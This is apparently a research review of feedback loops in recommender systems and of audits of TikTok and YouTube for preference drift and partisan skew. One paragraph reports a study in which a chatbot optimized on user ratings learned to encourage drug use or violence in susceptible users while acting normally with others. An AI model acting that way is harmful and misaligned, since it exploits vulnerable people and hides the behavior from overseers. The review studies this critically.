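*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interest in an item rises a little after each click and falls a little each time they ignore it. A user with an interest of 0 clicks half the time, and one with an interest of 1 clicks 73% of the time. The second user clicks more often than not, so their interest tends to rise. If each response changes interest by 0.01, the largest amount in the simulation, interest takes about 160 showings to rise from 1 to 2, where the user clicks 88% of the time. Nothing in the model pulls interest back, so it keeps growing. If a user starts at −1, their interest tends to fall in the same way.

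Jiang and colleagues prove that this kind of runaway change occurs under mild conditions. Roughly, it occurs if a recommender keeps showing an item and the user's interest in it always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below that level.

They then compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps, averaging the results of 30 runs. Interests changed fastest under the recommender that always chose the items whose clicks reinforced interest most, a strategy that also maximized long-run clicks. Next came a recommender that knew users' interests exactly and showed them their current favorites without planning ahead. Interests changed more slowly under two algorithms that had to learn them from clicks, and most slowly under random recommendations. Better prediction can therefore speed up preference change even when the recommender does not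 plan ahead.

Jiang and colleagues suggest continually adding new items, so that a recommender never has to show the same one indefinitely. Adding randomness to the recommendations is less reliable, because it can help the recommender find the items that reinforce interest most.

Their model treats each item separately, but a real recommender uses a click on one woodworking video to predict interest in others. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) account for this in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* by studying matrix factorization, a common method that describes each user and item with a list of numbers and predicts liking from how well the lists match. Suppose the recommender predicts a 60% chance that a user will like woodworking videos, but earlier videos have already raised the true chance to 63%. The recommender corrects its prediction upward, and the user's interest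 rises again. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the numbers describing the user keep growing, which in their simulations pushes the chance of liking each item toward 0% or 100%.

The recommender in this model only corrects its prediction errors. But the model assumes that the user's true preference always lies slightly beyond the recommender's estimate, whichever way that estimate leans. The estimate can never match the preference, so the result follows quite directly from the assumption. Kalimeris and colleagues used real film and song ratings in some simulations, but only to set the starting points for users and items. The rule for how preferences change still came from the model.

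They also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender, using people for whom an average of more than 25% of the videos shown in a week contained borderline nudity. They cut the ranking scores of such videos to a tenth for 37,000 of these users and left the feeds of another 37,000 unchanged. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively less of this content, while their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The study measured what people saw and did, so it can't show whether their preferences changed. But the rise in engagement suggests that the recommender had been showing these users so much of this content that they engaged less. That looks more like a feedback loop that went too far than a recommender increasing engagement by changing its users.

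Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people move toward content they like and away from content they dislike. They represent the user's preferences $p_t$ and the recommended item $q_t$ as directions, and the user's liking for the item as $p_t^{\top} q_t$, which runs from −1 to 1. After each recommendation, the preferences become

$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta \,(p_t^{\top} q_t)\, q_t,$$

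where $\eta$ controls how easily the user changes and the result is rescaled to length 1. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1 and a user's liking for an item starts at only 0.2. If the recommender shows nothing else, liking reaches 0.47 after ten showings and 0.96 after thirty.

Maximizing liking is therefore almost trivial in this model. The recommender can pick nearly any item the user likes slightly and repeat it until they love it. If it gives each user the available item closest to their preferences, people whose tastes differ somewhat end up wanting the same thing, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse".

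They also looked for ways to keep users' preferences from changing. Always showing the item closest to the user's original preferences doesn't work unless the match is exact, because the user gradually moves toward that item. A random mixture of items can work better. For example, someone whose preferences lie between jazz and folk could receive both in proportions such that their effects on the user cancel out. This requires a sufficiently varied catalogue and a good estimate of the user's original preferences.

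How far preferences move in these models depends on what counteracts the movement. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) gives each user an innate opinion. A user who gradually stops using the platform returns to that opinion, and one who clicks more selectively can limit how far they drift. People can also tire of content that is too similar, which works against a runaway loop. Jiang and colleagues' model has no such counteracting force, and interest can grow without limit.

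A feedback loop can also preserve a recommender's mistake about what a user already wants. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes how a recommender that underestimates a user's interest in a category rarely shows that category, so it gets few clicks that could correct the mistake. A temporary campaign like the one in that experiment can supply the missing data.

### More realistic simulated users

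Language models can simulate users with more varied responses than a table of click probabilities. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used them to train a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In therapy-style conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use or violence when users would reward it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to identify them and behaved normally with the rest. Filtering the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The 2% result shows that harmful behavior can be concentrated in a small group. However, background details implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and a viewing history would rarely make this so obvious. The therapy conversations also lasted only one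 turn, so the chatbot was exploiting what users already wanted. In a separate two-turn setting, it learned to push hesitant users toward harmful actions that would improve their later ratings. This is closer to learning to manipulate preferences, though Williams and colleagues call the setup unrealistic.

Another approach is to fit simulated users to records of real behavior. KuaiSim, for example, draws on logs from the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) uses KuaiSim to train recommenders on clicks over sessions of up to 20 interactions, with a penalty for boring users with similar videos. *RecoMind* (2025) uses a platform's existing prediction models as simulated users, so engineers don't have to build a simulator from scratch.

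These projects aim to improve engagement or satisfaction, and their simulators may not be good for studying preference change. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) reports that in its version of KuaiSim, clicks varied little from user to user, while likes depended more on individual preferences. If all users click at similar rates, a recommender rewarded for clicks has little to gain by changing users' preferences. Short sessions reduce the possible gain further.

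*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) checks whether its simulated users respond to their own histories. The researchers took people who strongly liked some category, changed their past ratings in it from five stars to one, and found that the simulator revised its predictions of how they would engage. But any good predictor should make different predictions for someone who gave one star instead of five, even if that person's preferences never change. The test shows that the simulator uses a person's history, but not that it has learned how recommendations change people. The researchers then compared recommenders by total reward over ten turns.

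Fitting a simulator to real logs can even make recommendations appear to change users when they don't. Suppose a platform showed woodworking videos mainly to people it already knew to be enthusiasts, using information that is missing from the logs. In those logs, people who saw woodworking videos would go on to click on more of them, and a simulator could wrongly attribute the later clicks to the earlier videos. A recommender trained in that simulator might then show woodworking to everyone, losing clicks at first in order to create an interest that real users would never develop. Logs in which the platform chose some recommendations at random would help separate the effect of a video from the reasons for showing it.

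## What have audits of YouTube and TikTok found?

Audits of TikTok and YouTube mainly test the exposure claim. They have found that recommendations soon come to resemble what an account watches, but the results vary after that. Some political accounts kept receiving about the same amount of political content for two weeks, while others received less over time. The best-known shift toward more extreme videos was small. Platform policies changed between the studies, and results from before 2025 describe the recommenders in use at the time.

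### TikTok in 2025 and 2026

For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 sock puppet accounts from US addresses, 64 in September 2025 and four in January 2026. Each account simulated an interest in one of four polarizing topics: the flat-earth conspiracy theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics. The September accounts also watched cooking videos as a neutral comparison.

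Each account began by searching for videos on its topic and watching 25 that matched its assigned side of the debate. After a day's pause, it scrolled through its "For You" feed for up to about an hour a day, for 15 days in September or 9 in January. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1, to classify whether each video matched the account's interests, based on the video's description and audio transcript. If the video matched, the account watched to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise the account moved on after a second or two. On videos the researchers had labeled by hand, the model got the topic right at least 95% of the time and the side at least 90% of the time.

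Pecher and colleagues measured three kinds of drift:

- *Preference-aligned drift* is a change in the share of the feed that matches the account's interests, whether in cooking or in the polarizing topic.
- *Polarization-topic drift* is a change in the balance between the polarizing topic and cooking, on a scale from −1 (all cooking) to 1 (all polarizing).
- *Polarization-stance drift* is a change in the balance between the two sides of the polarizing topic, again from −1 to 1.

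For example, if a vaccine account's feed went from mostly unrelated videos to mostly cooking videos, it would show preference-aligned drift and topic drift toward cooking. It would not show stance drift unless the stance of the few remaining vaccine videos also reversed.

Half of the September accounts started with equal numbers of cooking and polarizing videos. Matching videos soon made up about 70% of their feeds, but almost all of these were about cooking. After three days, the researchers had these accounts watch another 25 videos on their polarizing topic, which made very little difference.

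The other half started with only the polarizing topic, though they also watched and liked any cooking videos that TikTok offered. Their feeds depended heavily on the topic. Together, the eight climate change accounts saw 6 videos on their topic in 15 days, while the vaccine accounts saw 126, the flat-earth accounts 735 and the US politics accounts 5,117. Each politics account saw an average of about 43 political videos a day, and each vaccine account saw about one vaccine video. In the flat-earth accounts, cooking videos overtook flat-earth videos after five days. Cooking also filled more than half of the vaccine accounts' feeds toward the end. In the politics accounts, political videos quickly reached 60% to 80% of the feed and cooking settled at around a quarter, after which the balance between the two held steady.

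Pecher and colleagues suspect that TikTok holds back topics prone to misinformation. They argue that popularity can't fully explain the difference, because the most common hashtags about vaccines and US politics have similar numbers of uses, around 20 to 30 million. But the accounts' own behavior probably contributed. They liked every cooking video but skipped any vaccine video that took the wrong side, so a recommender that learns from such responses would get positive feedback on cooking and mixed feedback on vaccines. Jiang and colleagues modeled this kind of feedback loop, and here it led away from polarizing content.

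Where there were enough videos to judge, accounts that started with one side of a topic showed no stance drift. Conservative and liberal accounts both kept receiving mostly videos from their own side, with occasional ones from the other, and neither side's share grew steadily. The feeds contained too few relevant videos to judge drift on climate change, or for accounts that started with videos debunking flat-earth claims or opposing vaccines.

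The only stance drift appeared in the four January accounts, which watched and liked both sides of US politics. Their feeds' score moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 over nine days, further toward videos opposing right-wing politics. If the score is the difference between the two sides' shares, the left-leaning share rose from about 85% to 90%. Most of the imbalance was therefore there when measurement began, even though the accounts had started with 25 videos from each side. Pecher and colleagues say that political events at the time may explain part of it, and that an audit would have to run for months to establish a long-term drift.

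An audit's length can also affect its conclusions. In the September run, matching videos fell to about 20% of the politics accounts' feeds near the end of day 3 and again near the end of day 6, then recovered each time. Pecher and colleagues interpret these drops as exploration, in which a recommender shows unfamiliar videos to learn more about the user. Researchers who stopped on day 3 might have concluded that TikTok steers people away from politics.

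Results from TikTok have also been hard to repeat. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) redid earlier audits and reports that their findings reproduced poorly and stayed valid only for a short time. For instance, earlier work found that watching more than 75% of a video had little additional effect on later recommendations, but in the new audit, watching the whole video had more effect. The new audit still found strong personalization. Feeds changed steadily for accounts that watched some videos longer than others, while the feeds of control accounts stayed stable. The paper concludes that TikTok could lead people to niche and perhaps extreme content even if they never like or follow anything.

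Pecher and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which TikTok led accounts toward far-right videos that they had not sought out. They did not find this pattern in their own audit. The studies differ in date, in how their accounts behaved and in what they count as political, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

### TikTok during the 2024 election

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit of TikTok's political recommendations. Every week from late April to early November 2024, the researchers set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. On most accounts, they played up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos over one day, then played whatever the "For You" feed recommended for six days. They left out the political videos on a few accounts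 to provide a neutral comparison. Of 567 attempted runs, 323 met the researchers' standards, and these produced more than 280,000 recommendations.

*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, most of it attacking Democrats. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts received, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what Republican accounts received.

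TikTok's recommendations may have leaned Republican because Republican videos were more popular. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues drew random samples of videos, giving those with more likes, shares, comments or followers a greater chance of selection. None of the 48 versions they tried leaned as Republican as the actual recommendations, and most leaned Democratic. This rules out popularity as measured by public counts, but it can't rule out measures that only TikTok sees, such as how long people watch. They estimated that any such measure would have to favor Republican videos by 98 times as much as likes do.

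The comparison has two weaknesses. The Republican channels used to start the accounts were more often run by independent creators, while the Democratic ones more often belonged to officeholders. A recommender might treat these two kinds of channel differently whatever their politics. The researchers could also classify only videos with English transcripts, which made up 23% of the distinct videos recommended.

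The preprint *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) reports that TikTok gave partisans more content from their own side "over time", with the larger increase for Republicans. But each week's figures come from new accounts, so they don't show whether an individual account's feed drifted. They show that a new account in October got a more partisan feed than a new account in May, which could reflect the approaching election. Within a single run, the amount of political content jumped after the first day and then declined as the account watched more recommendations, though it stayed well above the neutral accounts' level.

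In both the 2024 audit and Pecher and colleagues' 2025 audit, the amount of political content roughly followed what the accounts did. The 2024 accounts stopped favoring political videos after the first day and watched whatever came up, so TikTok received no further sign of a special interest in politics, and the amount declined. The 2025 accounts kept liking political videos and skipping unrelated ones, and the amount stayed steady.

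*Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (Ge, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) reports another audit of the same election, in which about 200 sock puppets viewed more than 217,000 different videos. In this audit, however, even accounts that engaged only with news and politics received an average of fewer than 0.30 news videos and only 1.60 other political videos per session. Most election content came from ordinary users rather than news organizations. *How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok* (2025) describes a similar audit in which each account followed 12 channels, with different mixes of lifestyle influencers and news. Every group saw campaign posts, but accounts that followed more news channels saw more of them.

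So one audit found a mostly political feed and another found almost no political content, although both used accounts that showed a clear interest in politics. The first ran in 2025, after the election, and its accounts liked and bookmarked every matching video. Without accounts that behave identically in both periods, we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from TikTok and how much from the accounts.

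Real users' records could settle some of this because they can cover months of ordinary use. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) combined users' TikTok histories with bot accounts to study how the recommender balances exploration against exploitation (showing people more of what they already seem to like). But a user whose feed is mostly exploitation could be getting the same kinds of videos month after month. According to *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), earlier research had not linked how users change over time to TikTok's recommendations. Researchers have therefore learned more from the donated histories studied so far about how personalized TikTok is than about whether it changes what people like.

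### Sock puppets on YouTube

The little evidence on Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos, covers a narrow set of subjects. *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) compared still images and text from successive recommendations. The content changed substantially as the recommendations went on when the starting videos were about the South China Sea dispute, but stayed fairly stable when they were about general subjects. Such changes do not necessarily lead to more extreme videos. Pecher and colleagues describe a large study of Shorts, covering the same dispute and a presidential election in Taiwan, in which recommendations quickly moved to entertainment and other nonpolitical videos.

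Most research on YouTube concerns its longer videos and dates from before 2025. The first large audits used accounts with no viewing history. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) summarizes two of them, one of which found that about 5% of recommendation paths led from moderate channels to extreme ones, while the other found 16%. Haroon and colleagues thought these figures were probably too low, because a recommender can't personalize its suggestions without a viewing history.

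Their own audit, published in its final form in 2023, used 100,000 sock puppet accounts. Each built a watch history by playing 100 videos for 30 seconds apiece, all from one of five political categories: left, center-left, center, center-right or right. The researchers then recorded each account's homepage. They also started a new video and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row, as YouTube's autoplay would.

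To place a video politically, Haroon and colleagues looked at which politicians and commentators people followed if they had shared the video on Twitter. If those people followed $C$ conservative and $L$ liberal figures in total, the video's slant was

$$\text{slant} = \frac{C - L}{C + L},$$

which runs from −1 for the most liberal audience to 1 for the most conservative. Videos below −0.6 counted as left and those from 0.6 upward as right.

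Homepages leaned toward the politics of what each account had watched. The median slant was −0.25 for left accounts, −0.04 for center accounts and 0.29 for right accounts. Haroon and colleagues present this as ideological bias, which it is relative to the center accounts. But the homepages of left and right accounts were much less slanted than the videos those accounts had watched. The right accounts, for example, had watched only videos with a slant of at least 0.6.

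The political mix also changed along the "up next" trails. The researchers spread the starting videos evenly over the five categories, so each made up 20%. After 20 recommendations, right-wing videos made up about 27% of those shown to right accounts, 1.37 times their starting share. Left-wing videos made up about 26% of those shown to left accounts, 1.32 times their starting share. Because the starting mix did not reflect anyone's tastes, some increase was likely as soon as YouTube began to personalize. The shares at the twentieth step do not by themselves show that they were still growing.

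In a separate calculation to test whether recommendations became more extreme, Haroon and colleagues took only the right-wing videos shown to right accounts and found that their average slant rose from 0.78 to 0.83 along the trail. For left-wing videos shown to left accounts, it went from −0.80 to −0.86. Accounts in the three middle categories showed no such movement. An increase of 0.05 is an eighth of the width of the right-wing category, which runs from 0.6 to 1. The measure also depends on who shared a video, so a mild video that only committed conservatives shared would count as extreme. The audit supports a drift toward videos with more one-sided audiences, but the effect is much smaller than the paper's title suggests.

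The current video affected "up next" recommendations much more than the account's history did. For each point on the left-right scale, Haroon and colleagues compared the share of right accounts' recommendations that fell to the left of it with the same share for center accounts. The largest gap was 23 percentage points when each account started from a video matching its own politics, but 6 points when both started from a center video. For left accounts, the gap fell from 13 points to 2.5.

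Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, similarly found that in August 2022 watching videos on a topic affected YouTube's homepage more than the recommendations shown beside a video. Each of their accounts watched 40 videos, for up to 30 minutes per video, on the alt-right, criticism of religion, the political left or the political right. Videos on the watched topic became more common on the homepage but never made up more than half of the recommendations there.

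Liu and colleagues then tried to remove the topic. Repeatedly clicking "Not interested" on recommended videos eliminated an average of 88% of such recommendations from the homepage, although 44% of the 300 YouTube users they surveyed didn't know the button existed. Haroon and colleagues instead trained a program to choose videos that would balance the homepage, and played them while the user was away. This generally worked, but less well for right-leaning accounts. Both experiments suggest that a lopsided homepage is fairly easy to change by changing the account's activity.

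### What people watched on YouTube

Browsing-log audits follow real people, who can ignore recommendations, search for something else or leave. The best known is a 2021 study by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues, which followed more than 300,000 people. According to Haroon and colleagues, homepage recommendations led to 8.5% of views of extreme videos, and recommendations beside other videos led to 31.8%. The remaining 60% or so must have come from elsewhere, such as a search, a subscription or a link on another site.

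Recommendations therefore play a substantial part in the viewing of extreme videos, but this does not show that people's viewing became more extreme. Haroon and colleagues emphasize that a significant percentage of people in the study moved from moderate to extreme videos. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) stresses the average, and reports that in panel studies, consumption of radical content did not increase over the months or during longer sessions. Both statements can be true, because people who move away from extreme videos can offset those who move toward them. The panel studies also found that people who watched radical videos on YouTube tended to visit similar material on other sites, which suggests that many were already interested in it when they came to YouTube.

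Annie Chen and colleagues studied how people reached extreme channels. In their early report on 915 people, summarized by Haroon and colleagues, 9.2% watched at least one video from an extreme channel, but fewer than 1% of the recommendations that people followed led to one. Their 2023 article, *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, reports that viewers often subscribed to these channels or arrived through links from outside YouTube, and that non-subscribers rarely saw or followed recommendations to them.

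However, subscriptions and recommendations can affect each other. Someone who subscribes to a channel is likely to see more of its videos recommended, and some subscriptions may have begun with a recommendation months before the records start. The logs usually record where a visit came from but not how the viewer first became interested.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also point out that browsing records contain what people clicked, but not the recommendations they saw and passed over. If YouTube offered ten extreme videos to someone who ignored them all, the records would look the same as if YouTube had offered none.

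In a 2022 study, Megan Brown and colleagues had people use their real accounts but follow set rules for clicking on recommendations, so that their past viewing could influence what YouTube offered but their choices during the test could not. Liberals and conservatives got somewhat different recommendations. Brown and colleagues described the echo chambers as mild, and few participants reached extreme content. As with the homepage results from Haroon and colleagues' sock puppets, recommendations leaned toward a person's politics, but Brown and colleagues' results give less support to the idea that recommendations lead people toward extremes.

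### Bots that replay real histories

None of these designs shows what a particular person would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) approached this problem with counterfactual bots, which first copy a real person's YouTube viewing and then follow the site's recommendations.

The histories came from Nielsen, an audience-research company that recorded the desktop browsing of a panel of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers selected 125 histories of 120 videos each. Thirty-two were almost entirely centrist and 93 contained varying amounts of far-right content. Only 1.12% of all the histories they sampled belonged to the far-right group, so a random sample of 125 would have included one or two.

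For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos. One then watched the person's next 60, exactly as the person had. The other three made 60 choices from YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules:

- Always take the "up next" video.
- Pick at random from the top 30 videos in the sidebar.
- Pick at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

All three kinds of rule-following bot watched less partisan videos, on average, than the bots that kept copying the person. For centrists, the gap was small by the usual convention, with an effect size below 0.2 in Hosseinmardi and colleagues' 2023 preprint. It grew with the amount of far-right content in the history. Tests with far-left histories, and with bots that subscribed to the person's three most visited channels, gave similar results.

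The researchers scored each video by its channel, with zero as nonpartisan and higher numbers further right. In their statistical model of the "up next" bots, the gap started at 0.029 and widened by 0.003 for every far-right video in the first 60. For someone who watched 40 far-right videos and no other political ones, the model predicts a gap of roughly 0.15. This is a large difference, since their graphs of average scores run only from −0.24 to 0.24. The starting gap was 0.047 for the homepage and 0.016 for random choices from the sidebar.

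The gap did not change consistently with the number of recommendations the bots had followed. This is evidence against a rabbit hole in which each recommendation followed leads to slightly more partisan videos, at least over 60 videos. But the model explained only 3% to 7% of the variation in the gap between videos, so YouTube may have moved some bots toward more partisan videos while moderating what the bots saw on average.

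Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that users' preferences matter more than the recommender, and that its role is "if anything, a moderating" one. A careful reading of this result is that YouTube's recommendations were less partisan than what heavy partisans chose to watch. They could still have been more partisan than what a centrist would receive, as Haroon and colleagues found. The two audits measure different gaps. Haroon and colleagues compared a right-wing account's recommendations with a centrist account's, while the counterfactual bots compared them with the viewer's own choices. (Those choices may themselves reflect recommendations from earlier years, which the histories don't include.)

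People who watch several far-right videos in a row tend to watch more partisan videos afterward. The researchers used the same method to test whether the recommender was overreacting to these bursts. They looked at histories in which two to four of the last six videos before the switch were far-right. The person whose history the bots copied usually went on to watch more partisan content than the rule-following bots did, and the gap grew with the size of the burst. In these histories, the person's continued interest explained the later viewing better than a sudden rush of far-right recommendations did.

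#### How quickly YouTube forgot

In a second experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist's history. The researchers measured how many centrist videos it took before the earlier viewing stopped affecting YouTube's recommendations. Sidebar recommendations became indistinguishable from a centrist's after about 30 videos, and far-right videos had disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40.

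The homepage changed more slowly. Its average slant also became neutral after about 30 videos, but a small share of far-right recommendations remained after 90. When bots had watched 120 far-right videos instead of 30, the homepage became moderate more gradually and was still changing when the experiment ended, 120 videos after the switch. The sidebar recovered at about the same rate in both cases. This fits the earlier audits by Haroon and Liu, in which an account's history affected the recommendations around a video less than those on the homepage.

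The researchers used histories from panel members who had watched at least 140 videos in 15 months, so a light viewer could take more than three months to watch thirty. The bots went through several months of real viewing in two or three days. Hosseinmardi and colleagues doubt that this affected the recommendations much, but they could not rule it out. If YouTube responds to how often someone returns or how many weeks an interest lasts, these bots would have given it misleading information. The histories also came only from desktop computers, and the bots ran in early 2023.

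YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, before any of these histories began. According to Hosseinmardi and colleagues, the company claimed that the changes cut watch time for borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. They caution that their results apply only to the period after the changes. Nobody outside the company can rerun the older system, so the counterfactual bots can't show whether the early accounts of radicalization on YouTube were wrong or had become outdated.

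### The audits side by side

The political leaning of the recommendations has also varied. Ibrahim and colleagues found a Republican lean on TikTok in 2024, but the same group's 2023 study of YouTube found a left lean. In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues' two-sided accounts on TikTok received mostly left-leaning videos. Changes in the supply of videos or in current events might produce this pattern, but a fixed tendency of engagement algorithms to favor one side would not.

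| Study | Platform | Period | Measure | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pecher and colleagues | TikTok | September 2025 and January 2026 | Topics and sides in the feeds of 68 sock puppets, for up to 16 days | Cooking displaced climate and vaccine videos; US politics stayed high; no stance drift for one-sided accounts, a small one (−0.7 to −0.8) for two-sided accounts |
| *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* | YouTube Shorts | Published 2025 | Change in images and text along recommendation chains | Substantial drift for South China Sea videos; little for general subjects |
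| Ibrahim and colleagues | TikTok | April to November 2024 | Partisan content in 323 week-long sock-puppet runs | About 11.5% more own-side content for Republican accounts; political content declined within runs |
| Ge and colleagues | TikTok | 2024 election | News and political videos per session, about 200 sock puppets | Fewer than 0.30 news and 1.60 other political videos, even for interested accounts |
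| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | YouTube | Histories from 2021–2022, bots in early 2023 | Partisanship of videos watched by counterfactual bots and by the people they copied | Bots watched less partisan videos; the sidebar forgot a far-right history in about 30 videos, the homepage more slowly |
| Liu and colleagues | YouTube | August 2022 | Share of recommendations on a watched topic | Never more than half of the homepage; "Not interested" removed 88% on average |
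| Haroon and colleagues | YouTube | Preprint 2022 | Slant of recommendations to 100,000 sock puppets, over 20 steps | Recommendations leaned toward past viewing; average slant of right-wing videos rose from 0.78 to 0.83 |
| Brown and colleagues | YouTube | Published 2022 | Recommendations to real people following set rules | Mild echo chambers; few people reached extreme content |
| Chen and colleagues | YouTube | Published 2023 | Routes to extreme channels in browsing records | Subscriptions and outside links were important; nonsubscribers rarely saw recommendations to these channels |
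| Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) | YouTube | Published 2021 | Viewing records of more than 300,000 people | No average increase in radical viewing; about 40% of extreme views came from recommendations |

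## Can an audit of recommendations detect a change in preferences?

To detect a change in preferences, researchers would have to offer people the same options before and after a period of recommendations and compare their choices. They would also need a similar group who received different recommendations, because tastes change for other reasons too. The audits of YouTube and TikTok recorded what the platforms recommended or what people watched. Inferring a change in preferences from those records requires further assumptions, which differ by study design.

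### Accounts with scripted tastes

A sock puppet has no preferences that a recommender could change. In the TikTok audit by Pecher and colleagues, a flat-earth account would have liked a flat-earth video on day 15 just as it would have on day 1, whatever TikTok had shown it in between.

Newer sock puppets behave more like people but have the same limitation. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the 2024 US election. A language model controlled each account, playing one of 14 personas based on census and survey data, and decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. X's algorithmic feed showed these accounts more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than its chronological feed did.

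The fixed persona is the strength of this method. Two accounts with the same persona respond to posts in the same way, so if only the age on their profiles differs, researchers can attribute a systematic difference in their feeds to age. In Morosini and colleagues' notation, an account's response $B_t$ to the post $Z_t$ follows

$$B_t \sim \pi(Z_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the persona. Earlier posts do not appear on the right-hand side. If recommendations changed what a user wants, the response would depend on those earlier posts too, so the design leaves out the effect that the influence claim describes.

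Sock puppets can also differ from ordinary users in ways that affect what they are recommended. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, cautions that new accounts with a single interest may not show how the platform treats people with several interests and a long history. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* requested the data that TikTok held on the audit's bots and concluded that the recommender may have ignored the bots' likes and follows in some scenarios.

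Sock puppets might still record traces of a learned strategy. If a recommender had learned to give up engagement now in order to change users, it would presumably treat a convincing puppet the same way and show it the unrewarding early videos. These videos would be hard to recognize, because in a short record, a recommender that gives up engagement to learn about a user can look just like one that gives it up to change the user. In Pecher and colleagues' politics feeds, for example, the share of matching videos twice fell to about 20%, which they interpreted as exploration.

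### Records of what people chose

Real people's tastes can change, but a browsing log records only their choices. Suppose the woodworking viewer watches five woodworking videos in January and twenty in June. He may have become keener on woodworking, he may have been just as keen in January but only later found good channels, or YouTube may have offered him more of these videos. The log would be the same in all three cases.

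Economists face a similar problem when they study purchases. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, builds on models of "state-dependent demand", in which past choices can affect later ones and people differ in their underlying tastes. It stresses that anyone estimating preferences from choices has to account for how recommendations influence those choices.

People may also be finding out what they already like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models consumers who learn their own preferences by trying things. Consumers who try enough variety learn what they like, but those who try too little can keep a mistaken view of their own tastes, and their evaluations can shift or contradict each other. For example, if every woodworking video our viewer sees has the same calm narrator, he can't tell whether he likes the joinery or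 the voice. When a video with a different narrator bores him, he may seem to have lost interest in woodworking.

Access to a platform's own records helps only partly. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) analyzed six months of records from a mobile news app with 1,583 user profiles. The records included users' stated interests, the articles on their recommendation lists and the articles they clicked. For 77% of users with enough data, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests, but this was still true for 62% when Park shuffled the stated interests between users. On days with a recommendation list, 11.3% of clicks went to articles on that day's list, compared with an expected 9.1% if the app had filled the lists at random from all the articles it recommended that day.

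Almost two thirds of clicks came through headline sections instead, so not every click can be treated as a response to the recommendation list. The low figure doesn't show that the app had little effect, because the headline sections may also have influenced people. The lists also made people's reading look more varied than it was, since the largest category made up 37% of recommended articles but 69% of clicks. Much of this gap came from comparing many recommendations with few clicks. When Park compared equal numbers of recommendations and clicks for users with enough data, the gap was about 7 percentage points.

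Even these records couldn't show a change in preferences. The app stored only each user's current interests, which users could edit at any time, so Park couldn't compare January's interests with June's.

Even in a randomized experiment, it is hard to tell from clicks whether users' preferences changed. The field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* showed that a campaign caused a later rise in engagement, but this could have happened because the campaign persuaded users or because the recommender adapted. To argue that adaptation was the better explanation, the researchers had to combine several kinds of indirect evidence, including which categories gained space in the feed and which users changed most.

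### Bots that replay a history

Counterfactual bots separate a person's choices from the recommender's current push. Hosseinmardi and colleagues define a user's preference as

$$\text{preference} = y_{\text{user}} - y_{\text{bot}},$$

where $y_{\text{user}}$ is the partisanship of what the person watched and $y_{\text{bot}}$ is the partisanship of what a bot watched when it copied the person's history and then followed recommendations.

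Suppose a centrist's viewing averaged 0 on this scale until recommendations in 2020 gave her a taste for partisan videos. In 2022 her viewing averages 0.12, while the bot's averages 0.04. The method attributes the difference of 0.08 to her preference, which is correct for 2022, but the difference would not exist without the 2020 recommendations. Researchers can use the bot to find out whether YouTube is now pulling her toward or away from partisan videos, but not how she came to want them.

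Some formal work on auditing also simplifies by treating preferences as fixed. In the causal diagram of *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024), a user's recommendations, feedback and history carry a time index, but the user's "true preference" does not. An auditor can use the framework to ask how a user's behavior would alter the recommendations while that preference stays constant.

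| Design | Exposure claim | Influence claim | Learning claim |
|---|---|---|---|
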